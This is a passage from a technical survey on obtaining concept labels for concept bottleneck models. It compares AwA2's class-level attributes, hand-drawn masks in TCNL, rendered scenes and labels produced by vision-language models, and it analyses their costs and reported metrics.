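$a_m^c$ is the table's value for attribute $m$ of animal $c$, present or absent. The numerator is the probability the classifier assigns to this value for photograph $x$, and the denominator is the fraction of training animals that have the value. Rare attributes therefore count for more. If a tenth of the training animals have stripes and the classifier gives stripes a probability of 80%, the score of every striped candidate is multiplied by 8. If four fifths have tails and the classifier gives a tail a probability of 90%, the factor is only about 1.1.

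With this method, Xian and colleagues correctly identified 46.1% of photographs of ten unseen animals, where guessing would give 10%. A method that matches photographs to whole rows reached 62.5%. Both methods scored higher on the usual ten test animals, at 58.7% and 80.3%, but six of those animals, including the leopard and the giant panda, weren't really unseen because the underlying image network had already trained on them.

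A small table is also easy to maintain. A zoologist could check all 85 entries for one animal in a few minutes, and correcting one entry corrects that label on every photograph of the animal. That is 746 photographs on average, ranging from 100 for the mole to 1,645 for the horse. A wrong entry mislabels just as many, and unlike Park and colleagues' random flips, these errors can't average out, because every photograph of the animal has the same one. Testing won't reveal the mistake either, because the test photographs take their labels from the same entry, so a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

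### Labels that a photograph cannot confirm

A close-up of a horse's head has the label "hooves". The table cannot record that the feet are out of the frame, so the model learns to predict "hooves" from a horse's face.

Animals of the same kind also differ from one another. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture lists "tusks" among the elephant's features. Most female Asian elephants have no visible tusks, but in AwA2 they all get the label. CUB's majority vote causes the same kind of error, though researchers can still go back to its original labels for individual birds, while AwA2 has no labels for individual animals.

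The elephant's list also includes "smelly", "timid", "smart" and "oldworld" (native to Africa, Asia or Europe), none of which can be seen in a photograph. These labels suited the original research, which needed to know what people associate with the word "elephant", but they are much less suitable for explaining how a network recognised a picture. If a CBM trained on the full table predicts "elephant" partly from the label "smart", it must have inferred "smart" from something else in the image.

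AwA2 gives each entry in the table both as a yes-or-no value and as a number for how strongly the attribute is associated with the species. Xian and colleagues used the numbers because earlier work had found that yes-or-no values gave weaker results in zero-shot learning. Researchers can use the numbers to tell a typical feature from an occasional one, but not to tell which individual elephants have tusks, because each number applies to a whole species.

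### Looking up attributes from the species

The easiest way to get "smelly" right is to recognise the species first and then recall its row. One of the methods that Xian and colleagues tested does this openly. It trains a classifier on the known animals only and computes each attribute from the result:

$$p(a_m \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(a_m \mid y_k)\, p(y_k \mid x)$$

The term $p(y_k \mid x)$ is the probability that photograph $x$ shows animal $y_k$, and $p(a_m \mid y_k)$ is the table's entry for attribute $a_m$ of that animal. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to zebra and 0.1 to horse, the probability of stripes is 0.9 and the probability of hooves is 1, even if the photograph shows only an ear.

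A CBM can learn the same calculation in its first part. Its second part then turns the row back into the species, which works as long as no two species have the same row. Suppose the hidden species prediction is correct for 98% of photographs, and species that the model confuses share 80% of their attributes. The concept predictions will then be correct 99.6% of the time, even though the model has not detected any attribute as such.

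Results from Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, suggest that something like this happens. They trained several concept-based models on a version of AwA2 with 74 concepts, and measured concept quality by AUC, where 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 1.00 for every model, including an ordinary CBM. An average that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so the 74 concepts' shortfalls from 1 can't add up to more than 0.37. If ten of the concepts are invisible in photographs, each model must still have predicted those ten with an average AUC of at least 0.96.

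That is impressive for "smelly" and "timid", and it is hard to explain unless the models infer them from the kind of animal. It doesn't follow that they also look up "stripes", which they may well see. But a high concept score can't tell the two apart. (Nor is such a score automatic on this dataset, since Park and colleagues' model did much worse even with unaltered labels.)

Unseen classes provide a better test. A horse shown to a model that has never seen one may look 60% like a zebra and 40% like a cow. Looking up the attributes then gives stripes a probability of 0.6, although the coat is visibly plain. A classifier that has learned what stripes look like should do better. Xian and colleagues compared direct prediction with looking up on four datasets, using only test classes absent from the image network's training:

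| Dataset | Unseen classes | Guessing | Attributes predicted directly | Attributes looked up from known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 10 animals | 10.0% | 46.1% | 35.9% |
| CUB | 50 birds | 2.0% | 40.0% | 24.0% |
| SUN Attribute | 72 scenes | 1.4% | 39.9% | 19.4% |
| aPascal/aYahoo | 12 mixed classes | 8.3% | 33.8% | 36.6% |

Direct prediction was clearly better on three of the four, so its classifiers had learned something about attributes that carries over to new classes, but it was still far from reliable. These classifiers learned from class-level labels too, and nothing in their training discouraged them from responding to the whole animal rather than the attribute.

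The same approach would work for a CBM, by training it on 40 animals and comparing its concepts with the table's rows for the other ten. Labelling each photograph in a small test set would be an even more direct test. For 500 photographs and 20 visible attributes, that would take one person less than six hours and cost about 67 dollars. These labels would show whether the model still predicts hooves when there are none in the picture.

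### Recovering finer concepts from coarse ones

Hill and colleagues wanted to reduce the labelling further, by labelling only broad concepts and letting a program find the narrower ones. For AwA2 they merged 15 of the 85 attributes into four:

| Coarse concept | Attributes it replaces |
|---|---|
| Patterned | Patches, spots, stripes |
| Distal limb (the end of a leg or arm) | Flippers, hands, hooves, pads, paws |
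| Teeth | Four types, such as chewing teeth and buck teeth |
| Weapons | Horns, claws, tusks |

The other 70 attributes stayed as they were. The method, Concept Splitting, starts from the concept embedding model described earlier, which stores a list of 16 numbers for each concept instead of a single probability. If the list for "patterned" tends to differ between zebras and leopards, it contains information about the kind of pattern. Concept Splitting extracts this information in four steps:

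1. Train a concept embedding model on the coarse concepts and the species.
2. For each coarse concept, divide the training photographs into those where the model predicts it and those where it doesn't, and collect the lists of numbers for each group.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each group. This is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each list from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. Here the stock has 12,288 features, of which about 32 are active for a typical photograph.
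4. Treat each feature as a possible finer concept. Photographs that activate it get the label "present", and the rest get "absent".

A second model then trains on the coarse labels and the new finer ones. In this hierarchical model, the probability of a coarse concept depends on the finer concepts beneath it:

$$\hat{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat{p}^{+} + 1 - \hat{p}^{-}\right)$$

Here $\hat{p}^{+}$ is the probability of the most likely finer concept that implies the coarse one, such as "stripes" for "patterned", and $\hat{p}^{-}$ is the probability of the most likely finer concept that occurs only when the coarse one is absent. If a user corrects the model's prediction for "stripes" to present, the model also sets "patterned" to present.

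To evaluate the discovered features, Hill and colleagues compared them with the finer labels they had held back. They paired each held-back concept with its best-matching feature if the AUC was above 0.7. The table gives the average AUC of the paired concepts on test images, and the same measure for a control model that had the same structure but was trained without finer labels.

| Dataset | Example of a split | With Concept Splitting | Control |
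|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | "Above 3" into 4, 5 and 6 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Coloured shapes | "Light colour" into exact colours | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| CUB | "Dark wing" into exact colours | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| AwA2 | "Patterned" into patches, spots and stripes | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| PseudoKitchens | "Contains fruit" into apples, pears and others | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The gain was largest on AwA2, and the hierarchical model still classified 98% of the animals correctly, the same as a network without concepts. But the averages exclude held-back concepts with no match, so a complete miss doesn't lower the score. The held-back labels also determined which features went into the second model. Without finer labels, someone would have to look through example photographs for each feature and decide what, if anything, it represents.

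For AwA2 itself, replacing 15 columns of the table with four saves only 550 entries, or 18 minutes at two seconds each. Filling in all 15 columns by hand would take 25 minutes. Because the model already recognises 98% of the animals, looking up the finer attributes of each predicted species in the table would give an AUC of roughly 0.98, well above the 0.88 that Concept Splitting achieved.

AwA2 is also a poor test of whether the method finds stripes. A feature that responds to zebras and tigers as animals would match the class-level label for "stripes" just as well as one that responds to the pattern.

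PseudoKitchens avoids this weakness. Hill and colleagues generated its 12,000 kitchen scenes by computer, and the task is to name the recipe from the ingredients shown. A fruit salad contains a random selection of fruit, so recognising the recipe doesn't reveal whether there is a banana. The improvement from 0.75 to 0.88 is therefore better evidence that the method separates real concepts. The labels take almost no effort to produce, because the rendering program already has each object's position. At ten seconds per image, rendering the whole set takes about 33 hours on one graphics card.

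The method is "without labels" only in the sense that it uses no new labels. All the models use image features from CLIP, whose training captions probably included the words "banana" and "stripes" many times.

On ImageNet, Hill and colleagues had no finer labels to compare with, so they asked 20 people to judge the concepts they discovered. The 55 coarse concepts, such as "plant" and "vehicle", came automatically from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They used CLIP to choose a name for each finer concept from 20,000 common words. The participants judged 67.9% of these names to be the same as the coarse concept or an example of it, compared with 4.0% for random words. When shown a photograph that supposedly had the finer concept, they agreed that it did in 54.8% of cases and disagreed in 38.7%. They agreed in 0.9% of cases for random photographs.

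Badly chosen names, rather than photographs, may explain some of the disagreements. But this was the only one of the tests in which people looked at individual photographs, and they rejected more than a third of the labels. The participants were mostly students and colleagues, with some friends and family of the researchers.

### Other public animal data

Schwalbe's survey of datasets for supervised concept analysis includes only one devoted to animals, CUB. Several general collections also contain animals, and most of them have labels for individual objects or pixels. aPascal/aYahoo has monkeys, wolves and zebras alongside mugs and buildings. Its labels describe single objects, but Xian and colleagues averaged them into one row per class for their zero-shot tests.

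| Dataset | Size | Level of label | Annotators | Known cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 37,322 images, 50 animals, 85 attributes | Class | People rating animals by name | 4,250 judgements per full set of ratings | Public, with freely licensed images |
| CUB | 11,788 images, 200 birds, 312 attributes | Image, plus positions of parts | Crowd workers | About 3.7 million labels | Public |
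| aPascal/aYahoo | 15,339 images, 32 classes, 64 attributes | Object | Crowd workers | About 980,000 labels | Public |
| COCO Attributes | About 180,000 objects, 196 attributes | Object | Crowd workers | About 3.5 million labels | Public |
| Pascal-Part | 10,103 images, 20 classes | Pixel, for parts | Human annotators | No known figure | Public, also as part of Broden |
| PartImageNet | About 24,000 images, 158 classes | Pixel, for parts | Human annotators | No known figure | Public |
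| ImageNet with WordNet | About 1.28 million training images, 55 coarse concepts | Class | A program, from the existing class labels | No extra labelling | Public |

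## TCNL: masks drawn for five mammals and four kinds of indoor scene

The AwA2 table gives every photograph of a zebra the same labels. At the opposite extreme, people can mark each concept by hand in every training photograph. Wang and Zhu (2022) did this for 4,500 photographs in *TCNL*. TCNL (Transparent and Controllable Network Learning) trains an image network so that separate groups of its internal features correspond to concepts people have chosen.

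Wang and Zhu found that most existing datasets, including COCO, did not suit the method, so they labelled photographs they collected from other datasets and the internet. Some of that work may have been avoidable, because Pascal-Part, one of Broden's sources, already has masks for the body parts of cats, dogs, cows and horses, which are all the mammals in TCNL except the panda.

### Choosing the concepts

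To avoid relying on their own judgement, Wang and Zhu asked 79 people to define the concepts. For mammals, these were "head", "torso", "leg" and "shape". Scenes were harder because different kinds have little in common (a theatre never contains a bed), so the participants also picked out the concepts that appeared in the most images, which were "bed", "sofa", "shelf" and "seat".

All five mammals have a head, a torso and legs. A CBM that predicted only whether these parts were present would predict the same values for a cat and a horse, so the labels have to record what each part looks like. The scene concepts have the opposite problem, because each of the four kinds of scene (bedrooms, living rooms, stores and theatres) has one obvious concept. Knowing that a photograph contains a bed adds little to knowing that it shows a bedroom.

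A concept instance in TCNL is a picture that isolates one concept in one photograph, such as the head of a particular cat. There are 500 photographs per class and four instances per photograph:

| | Classes | Photographs | Concept instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 5 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Scenes | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

For mammals, a program produced the "shape" instances with the Laplacian operator, which compares the brightness $I$ of each pixel with that of its neighbours:

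$$\nabla^2 I(x,y) \approx I(x+1,y) + I(x-1,y) + I(x,y+1) + I(x,y-1) - 4I(x,y)$$

The operator detects edges because its output is zero where brightness is even and large where brightness changes abruptly. That leaves three instances per photograph, or 7,500 in total, to mark by hand.

The number for scenes is puzzling, because even a photograph of a theatre has four instances, including one for "bed". Wang and Zhu don't explain what that instance shows when there is no bed. The simplest possibility is a blank picture. If every photograph contained only the one concept that fits its scene, people would have drawn 2,000 masks and the other 6,000 instances would be blank. The real number of masks is probably higher, since some bedrooms have sofas and many living rooms have shelves. Wang and Zhu promised to release both datasets, including the instances.

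### How the masks enter training

The network processes a photograph in four steps:

1. A few early layers compute simple features, such as colours and textures.
2. Four concept extractors, one per concept, turn these into separate sets of concept features.
3. A classifier combines all four sets and predicts the mammal or scene.
4. A part called the concept mapper tries to redraw each concept instance from the matching set of features.

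If the mapper can redraw a cat's head from the "head" features, those features must contain information about the head. Training therefore penalises the difference between the original instance $c$ and the redrawn one $\hat{c}$, averaged over the picture's $P$ pixels:

$$L_{similarity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(\hat{c}_p - c_p\right)^2$$

A second penalty comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell redrawn instances from original ones while the rest of the model learns to fool it. This discourages the blurred pictures that a squared error alone tends to produce. The full loss adds the usual penalty for wrong answers:

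$$L = \lambda L_{gan} + \mu L_{similarity} + \eta L_{classification}$$

where $L_{gan}$ is the discriminator's penalty, and $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\eta$ set the balance.

The two concept penalties change the extractors but not the early layers or the classifier. The penalty for wrong answers also changes the extractors, so training has to fit them to both the concepts and the correct answers.

Unlike in a CBM, the classifier gets the concept features themselves, and these can contain more information than the mapper needs to redraw the concept. The "head" features of a cow could include the grass behind it, which would help the classifier without changing the redrawn head. TCNL therefore does nothing to prevent leakage. A user also can't correct a concept by changing a single value, which is possible in a CBM.

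### Accuracy with and without the masks

Wang and Zhu compared TCNL versions of three standard networks with the ordinary versions:

| Network | Mammals, ordinary | Mammals, TCNL | Scenes, ordinary | Scenes, TCNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 68% | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 70% | 74% | 80% | 75% |
| AlexNet | 76% | 82% | 78% | 83% |

All three networks improved on mammals, but two got worse on scenes. If Wang and Zhu held out a fifth of the photographs for testing, differences of up to about 5 points could be due to chance, but VGG-11's 14-point gain on mammals would be too large to explain that way.

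Even so, 82% is a low score for telling cats, dogs, cows, horses and pandas apart. Hill and colleagues' models, which used features from CLIP, correctly classified 98% of AwA2's photographs, which cover 50 animals. AlexNet, the oldest of the three networks, also beat the much deeper ResNet-50 on mammals, which suggests that the networks were trained on these 2,500 photographs alone. Masks may help most in that situation, because they mark which pixels belong to the animal. A network already trained on millions of photographs would benefit less.

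TCNL also changes the network's structure, so the masks may not be responsible for the whole improvement. To isolate their effect, TCNL should be compared with a network that has the same four extractors but no concept penalties. Wang and Zhu trained a VGG network like this, but they used it to compare the redrawn pictures, not the accuracy.

### What the concept features represent

That comparison addresses a different doubt, that a powerful mapper might redraw heads well from almost any features. The two VGG-11 models differed only in whether their extractors learned from the concept penalties.

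| Concept | Error without concept penalties | Error with them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 222.67 | 54.82 | 75% |
| Torso | 113.50 | 48.03 | 58% |
| Leg | 95.07 | 26.47 | 72% |
| Shape | 357.95 | 205.06 | 43% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they usually do, the typical error for heads fell from about 15 to 7. The extractors had therefore learned something about the concepts that the mapper could not supply alone. Errors for different concepts are not comparable, because legs cover so few pixels that even a blank picture would be correct almost everywhere. The same applies to scenes, where any blank instances would lower the average error.

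In their other test, Wang and Zhu remove a concept from the photograph, for example by cutting out the head, and record how much each neuron's activation drops. Neurons with an above-average drop count as concept-related, and a higher share of them is supposed to mean a more interpretable network. TCNL raised this share for every mammal concept in all three networks and for every scene concept in VGG and AlexNet, but ResNet's share fell for "shelf" and "seat". Wang and Zhu suggest that the need to classify scenes correctly may have interfered with learning those two concepts.

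A more basic problem is that the measure compares each neuron's drop with the average drop and ignores how large that average is. Suppose cutting out the head lowers nine neurons by 1 and the tenth by 21. The average drop is 3, so only one neuron in ten counts as concept-related. In another network, five neurons drop by 0.1 and five by 0.3. Half are above the average of 0.2, so this network scores five times as high, although it hardly reacts to the missing head. The ResNet exceptions and the improvements elsewhere may therefore mean little.

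The 79 participants also ranked how important each mammal concept is when people recognise an animal. Wang and Zhu turned the rankings into weights and compared them with those of the VGG model, which they calculated from how sensitive its answer was to each set of features:

| | Head | Torso | Leg | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| VGG with TCNL | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

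The model gave "head" half the weight that people did, and relied most on "shape". Wang and Zhu's explanation is that the masks influence only the extractors, and the classifier can combine the features in any way that works.

This kind of mismatch isn't a fault in itself, since an explanation should describe what the network does, even if people would do something else. But the numbers are also an unreliable measure of the network's behaviour. An animal's outline includes the outline of its head, so some of the importance assigned to "shape" may belong to "head". Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the features. If the "head" features were twice as large and the classifier's weights for them half as large, every answer would stay the same, but the measured importance of "head" would be halved.

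### What the masks would cost

Wang and Zhu describe concept instances as easy to obtain through annotation, but don't report how long the labelling took or what it cost. The drawing times given earlier, 19 seconds per object for LabelMe and 79.2 for COCO, allow a rough estimate at 12 dollars an hour:

| Masks | Number | Hours at 19 s | Hours at 79.2 s | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 7,500 | 40 | 165 | 475 to 1,980 |
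| Scenes, one per photograph | 2,000 | 11 | 44 | 127 to 528 |
| Scenes, four per photograph | 8,000 | 42 | 176 | 507 to 2,112 |

The total is between about 600 and 4,100 dollars, far less than the 31,000 to 46,000 estimated for ADE20K. Body parts may take longer to draw than whole objects. A mask for "leg" can consist of four separate pieces, and no visible line marks where a cow's head ends and its torso begins, so annotators need a rule. But they have to draw the border between neighbouring parts only once.

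These totals are small because the datasets cover only eight concepts and nine classes. At the same rates, drawing three part masks on each of CUB's 11,788 photographs would take between 187 and 778 hours.

It is also unclear how many masks TCNL needs, or how accurate they must be, because Wang and Zhu never varied the number or quality of the masks. They could test this without new labelling by training separate models on a tenth of the masks, on a quarter of them, on masks with shifted outlines, and on the smallest box around each mask, which a program could draw. If boxes worked as well as exact outlines, most of the drawing would have been unnecessary.

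### Masks from text prompts

*SAM 3* (2025) introduced a model from Meta that can draw many such masks. Given a text prompt, such as "sofa", or an example image, it marks the matching objects in a photograph or video. It doubled the performance of earlier systems on SA-Co, a new benchmark for this task. Human and AI annotators produced its training data, but that work was done once and benefits everyone who uses the model.

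Someone who builds a dataset like TCNL's would then mostly check masks. If a check takes $t_{check}$ seconds, a new mask takes $t_{draw}$, and the checker rejects a share $r$ of the proposals, the average time per mask is

$$t = t_{check} + r \, t_{draw}$$

If checking a mask takes five seconds and a tenth of the masks need redrawing at COCO's speed, the average is 12.9 seconds per mask. The 7,500 mammal masks would then take 27 hours instead of 165 and cost about 320 dollars. With a five-second check and COCO's drawing speed, prompting saves time unless the checker rejects more than 94% of the masks. At LabelMe's faster drawing speed, the limit is 74%.

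Whether the rejection rate would be as low as a tenth depends on the concept. *SAM 3* reports that the model performs poorly on terms from outside the domains it was trained on, and needs extra training to adapt to them. It should handle "bed" and "sofa" easily, but it is much more likely to fail on the bone spurs in Koh and colleagues' x-rays. Even an everyday word can be ambiguous, since a store's "shelf" might or might not include the goods on it. Barriuso settled such questions with written rules. Given only a one-word prompt, the model may mask the shelf with or without the goods, and a checker who has no rule may accept both.

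Network Dissection tolerates small errors in the outlines, so prompting would help it most by widening the choice of concepts and images. Researchers could prompt for concepts that Broden lacks, using photographs that resemble the network's training images.

### Masks from a renderer

Hill and colleagues rendered the 12,000 scenes in PseudoKitchens to test Concept Splitting, and each scene comes with an exact mask for every visible ingredient. If the average scene shows five ingredients, drawing the same masks by hand at the speed of COCO's annotators would take 1,320 hours and cost almost 16,000 dollars.

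Hill and colleagues built the scenes in Blender, a free 3D graphics program. They arranged five kitchens by hand, wrote ten recipes with 29 ingredients, and found several 3D models of each ingredient where possible. A script then picks a kitchen and a recipe at random, varies the surfaces, lighting and camera position, and places the ingredients on tables and worktops without overlap. It also adds irrelevant objects such as saucepans.

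The human effort needed to make such a dataset depends on the number of different objects, not the number of images the script renders. To add a 30th ingredient, someone has to find suitable 3D models and render new scenes. Adding a concept to a collection of photographs means going through every photograph again.

Each image also comes with a file that contains everything needed to recreate it, including the position of every object. Researchers could therefore run the test that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed by rendering the same kitchen with and without the banana. They could also run the experiment missing from TCNL by starting with exact masks and then removing or distorting a known share of them.

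An object can be labelled exactly and still be hard to recognise. If only a dozen pixels of a garlic clove show from behind a saucepan, the mask for those pixels is correct, but somebody still has to decide whether the image counts as showing garlic. Some ingredients can't be seen at all, and a smoothie whose milk and yoghurt are hidden looks just like a fruit salad. This may be one reason why an ordinary network named only 67% of the recipes correctly and a CBM 66%.

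Rendered scenes may also be a poor probe dataset for networks trained on photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues got different explanations of one network from two sets of real photographs, and five rendered kitchens probably differ more from ordinary photographs than those two sets differ from each other.

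## Vision-language models in place of human annotators

A model like the one in *SAM 3* can draw masks from a text prompt, leaving people to check them. For labels on whole images, a vision-language model (VLM) could in principle do all the labelling. VLMs are trained on images together with text, so they can score how well a phrase such as "yellow belly" fits a photograph, or answer a question about the photograph. Several kinds of concept bottleneck model (CBM) now get their concept labels from VLMs, mostly for tasks that have no human concept labels.

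### From a class name to concept labels

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, start with only class names and photographs sorted by class. Their method, LaBo, has five steps:

1. GPT-3, a language model, describes each class in response to prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". This produces 500 sentences per class.
2. A smaller language model splits the sentences into short phrases, and a program removes class names. Otherwise "a cake made of carrot" could become a concept for the class "carrot cake".
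3. An algorithm selects up to 50 phrases per class. It favours phrases that CLIP associates with only a few classes, and phrases that differ from one another.
4. CLIP scores every photograph against every selected phrase.
5. A weighted sum of these scores predicts the class.

CLIP has an encoder $E_V$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, and another, $E_T$, that turns a phrase $t_j$ into a list of the same length. The concept's value is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

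$$c_j = \frac{E_V(x) \cdot E_T(t_j)}{\|E_V(x)\|\,\|E_T(t_j)\|}$$

This number has no natural cut-off between "present" and "absent". In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) therefore normalise it by subtracting its average over the training images and dividing by the standard deviation. If a photograph scores 0.28 for "yellow belly", and the average is 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the normalised score is 2. The photograph fits the phrase unusually well, but someone still has to decide whether 2 is high enough to call the belly yellow.

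Debole and colleagues describe three related methods. Post-hoc CBM also uses CLIP's scores directly as concept values, though it can instead learn its concepts from a labelled collection such as Broden. Label-free CBM trains its own concept predictor to reproduce CLIP's scores. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase, and labels a concept "present" if the detector finds a convincing match. VLG-CBM can also train on the image regions inside the boxes, which discourages the model from relying on the background.

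The most direct approach is to ask the model whether each concept appears in an image. For comparison, Debole and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, a yes-or-no question about every concept in every training image. If LLaVA gave no clear answer after a second request, they recorded the concept as absent.

Adding a concept with CLIP takes almost no extra computation, because CLIP encodes each image once and can then compare it with any number of phrases. LLaVA has to process the image again for each question. Debole and colleagues' three training sets required about 3.5 million answers. At the two seconds per judgement and 12 dollars an hour assumed earlier, human annotators would take almost 2,000 hours to give that many answers and would cost about 23,500 dollars.

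### One bird, two sets of labels

Debole and colleagues illustrate the process with a bird from CUB and 11 of its concepts:

| Concept | Dataset's label | VLM's label |
|---|---|---|
| Black upperparts | Present | Present |
| Yellow underparts | Present | Present |
| Buff wing | Present | Absent |
| Buff upperparts | Present | Absent |
| Brown upperparts | Absent | Present |
| Six other colours of wing, upperparts or underparts | Absent | Absent |

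The VLM's labels match the dataset's on eight of the 11 concepts. Two of the VLM's three "present" labels are right, so its precision is 67%. The dataset lists four concepts as present, and the VLM labels two of them as present, so its recall is 50%.

Buff is a pale yellowish brown, so the VLM may have identified the right patch of feathers but labelled its colour differently. CUB's crowd workers had similar trouble telling "red" from "rufous". The dataset's labels also describe the species rather than this bird, so the VLM may be right where it disagrees with the labels.

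### What 477 crowd workers found

LaBo needs no concept labels, but Yang and colleagues still needed people to find out whether its concepts were true and visible. They paid 477 crowd workers a total of 2,100 dollars. At 20 cents per class, generating phrases for all 1,815 classes in their 11 datasets would cost about 363 dollars. Checking a small sample therefore cost almost six times as much as generating the full list. (The sample also covered some alternative versions of the method.)

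For most datasets, the sample was the five most heavily weighted phrases for each of 20 classes. A worker saw one phrase with 12 photographs and ticked those it described. Two of the 12 were controls from other classes. Three workers judged each phrase, and the other ten photographs depended on the measure:

- *Factuality* used photographs of the class that the phrase was supposed to describe. Workers ticked 24.0% of them.
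- *Groundability* used the photographs with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase. Workers ticked 14.1% of them.

When CLIP picked the ten best examples of a concept, people typically accepted one or two. Workers also rejected 10.2% of the phrases for containing unknown words, 8.0% for making no sense and 4.8% for describing nothing visual.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the concepts are largely understandable, visual and factual. On ImageNet, the concepts scored better than phrases taken from WordNet or Wikipedia. But their average scores are low, even allowing for the fact that a phrase can be true of a species without being visible in every photograph, and that a long phrase fails if any part of it is wrong. The workers were also unreliable. Pairs of them agreed only 69.8% of the time, and Yang and colleagues discarded 18% of the responses because the worker had ticked a control.

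These explanations apply less to groundability, because CLIP could select examples from the whole dataset. Picking phrases at random instead of with the algorithm raised groundability to 22.5%, so part of the problem is that the algorithm tends to select very specific phrases, which are harder to match using CLIP.

Debole and colleagues found stranger entries in the published concept lists for CUB. Label-free CBM's list of bird concepts included "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond, and VLG-CBM's included "a trackpad or mouse". All three lists they examined contained descriptions of birdsong.

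### The same concepts with different annotators

To separate bad labels from bad concept lists, Debole and colleagues gave every model the dataset's own list of concepts. They used three datasets:

- Shapes3d consists of computer-generated rooms with one object in each. It has 42 concepts, such as "green wall", and the task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. It has 39 concepts, such as "smiling", and the task is to predict the person's gender.
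- CUB has the usual 112 concepts and 200 species of bird.

They call the original labels expert annotations, which is generous for CUB, whose labels are a majority vote among non-expert crowd workers. The VLMs' labels matched them as follows, averaged over concepts:

| VLM | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
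| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

CLIP had some human help, because Debole and colleagues used the true labels of some test images to set its cut-offs.

All three did badly on Shapes3d, even though its concepts are just colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images differ too much from the photographs the VLMs were trained on. Some of the concept names are also arbitrary, since the dataset distinguishes a "big object" from a "very big object" and an "enormous object".

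The good results on CUB may overstate how well LLaVA can label images, because the prompt begins by naming the image's class, as Debole and colleagues show in their appendix. LLaVA could therefore answer from learned associations with the species, without using the image. This shortcut would score well because CUB's labels are the same for every bird of a species. A VLM that relied on the image would lose points whenever a branch hid the belly, since the labels would still describe it.

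### Measuring the concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on each set of labels and measured the results in five ways. They scored the final answers by F1 and the concepts by AUC.

For leakage, they sort the $k$ concepts from the least to the most correlated with the answer. They train a simple classifier to predict the answer from the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts, and another from the model's predicted values. If the predicted values work better, they must carry extra information. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's, and negative gaps count as zero:

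$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_1^{true}(\ell)$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the highest possible score 1. For example, in a model with two concepts, the true values might give F1 scores of 0.5 with one concept and 0.9 with both, while the predicted values give 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3 and −0.05. The negative gap counts as 0, so the average is 0.15. $Z$ is 0.3, so the leakage is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5.

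Disentanglement measures whether each predicted concept carries information about one true concept or many. A program learns to predict the true concepts from the predicted ones and records how much it uses each. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of predicted concept $i$'s usefulness that goes to true concept $j$, the score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

The score is 1 if all the usefulness goes to a single concept and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The last measure is impurity, where lower is better. It compares the same pattern with how well the true concepts predict one another, so that a model isn't penalised for links between concepts that exist in the data.

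| Dataset | Model | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | CBM, human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| | CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | CBM, human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
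| | CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | CBM, human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
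| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Human labels gave the best concepts on all three datasets, as measured by AUC, disentanglement and impurity. Several VLM-based models still performed the task about as well as the CBM with human labels, or better. Label-free CBM, for instance, scored 0.96 on the Shapes3d task with a concept AUC of only 0.31.

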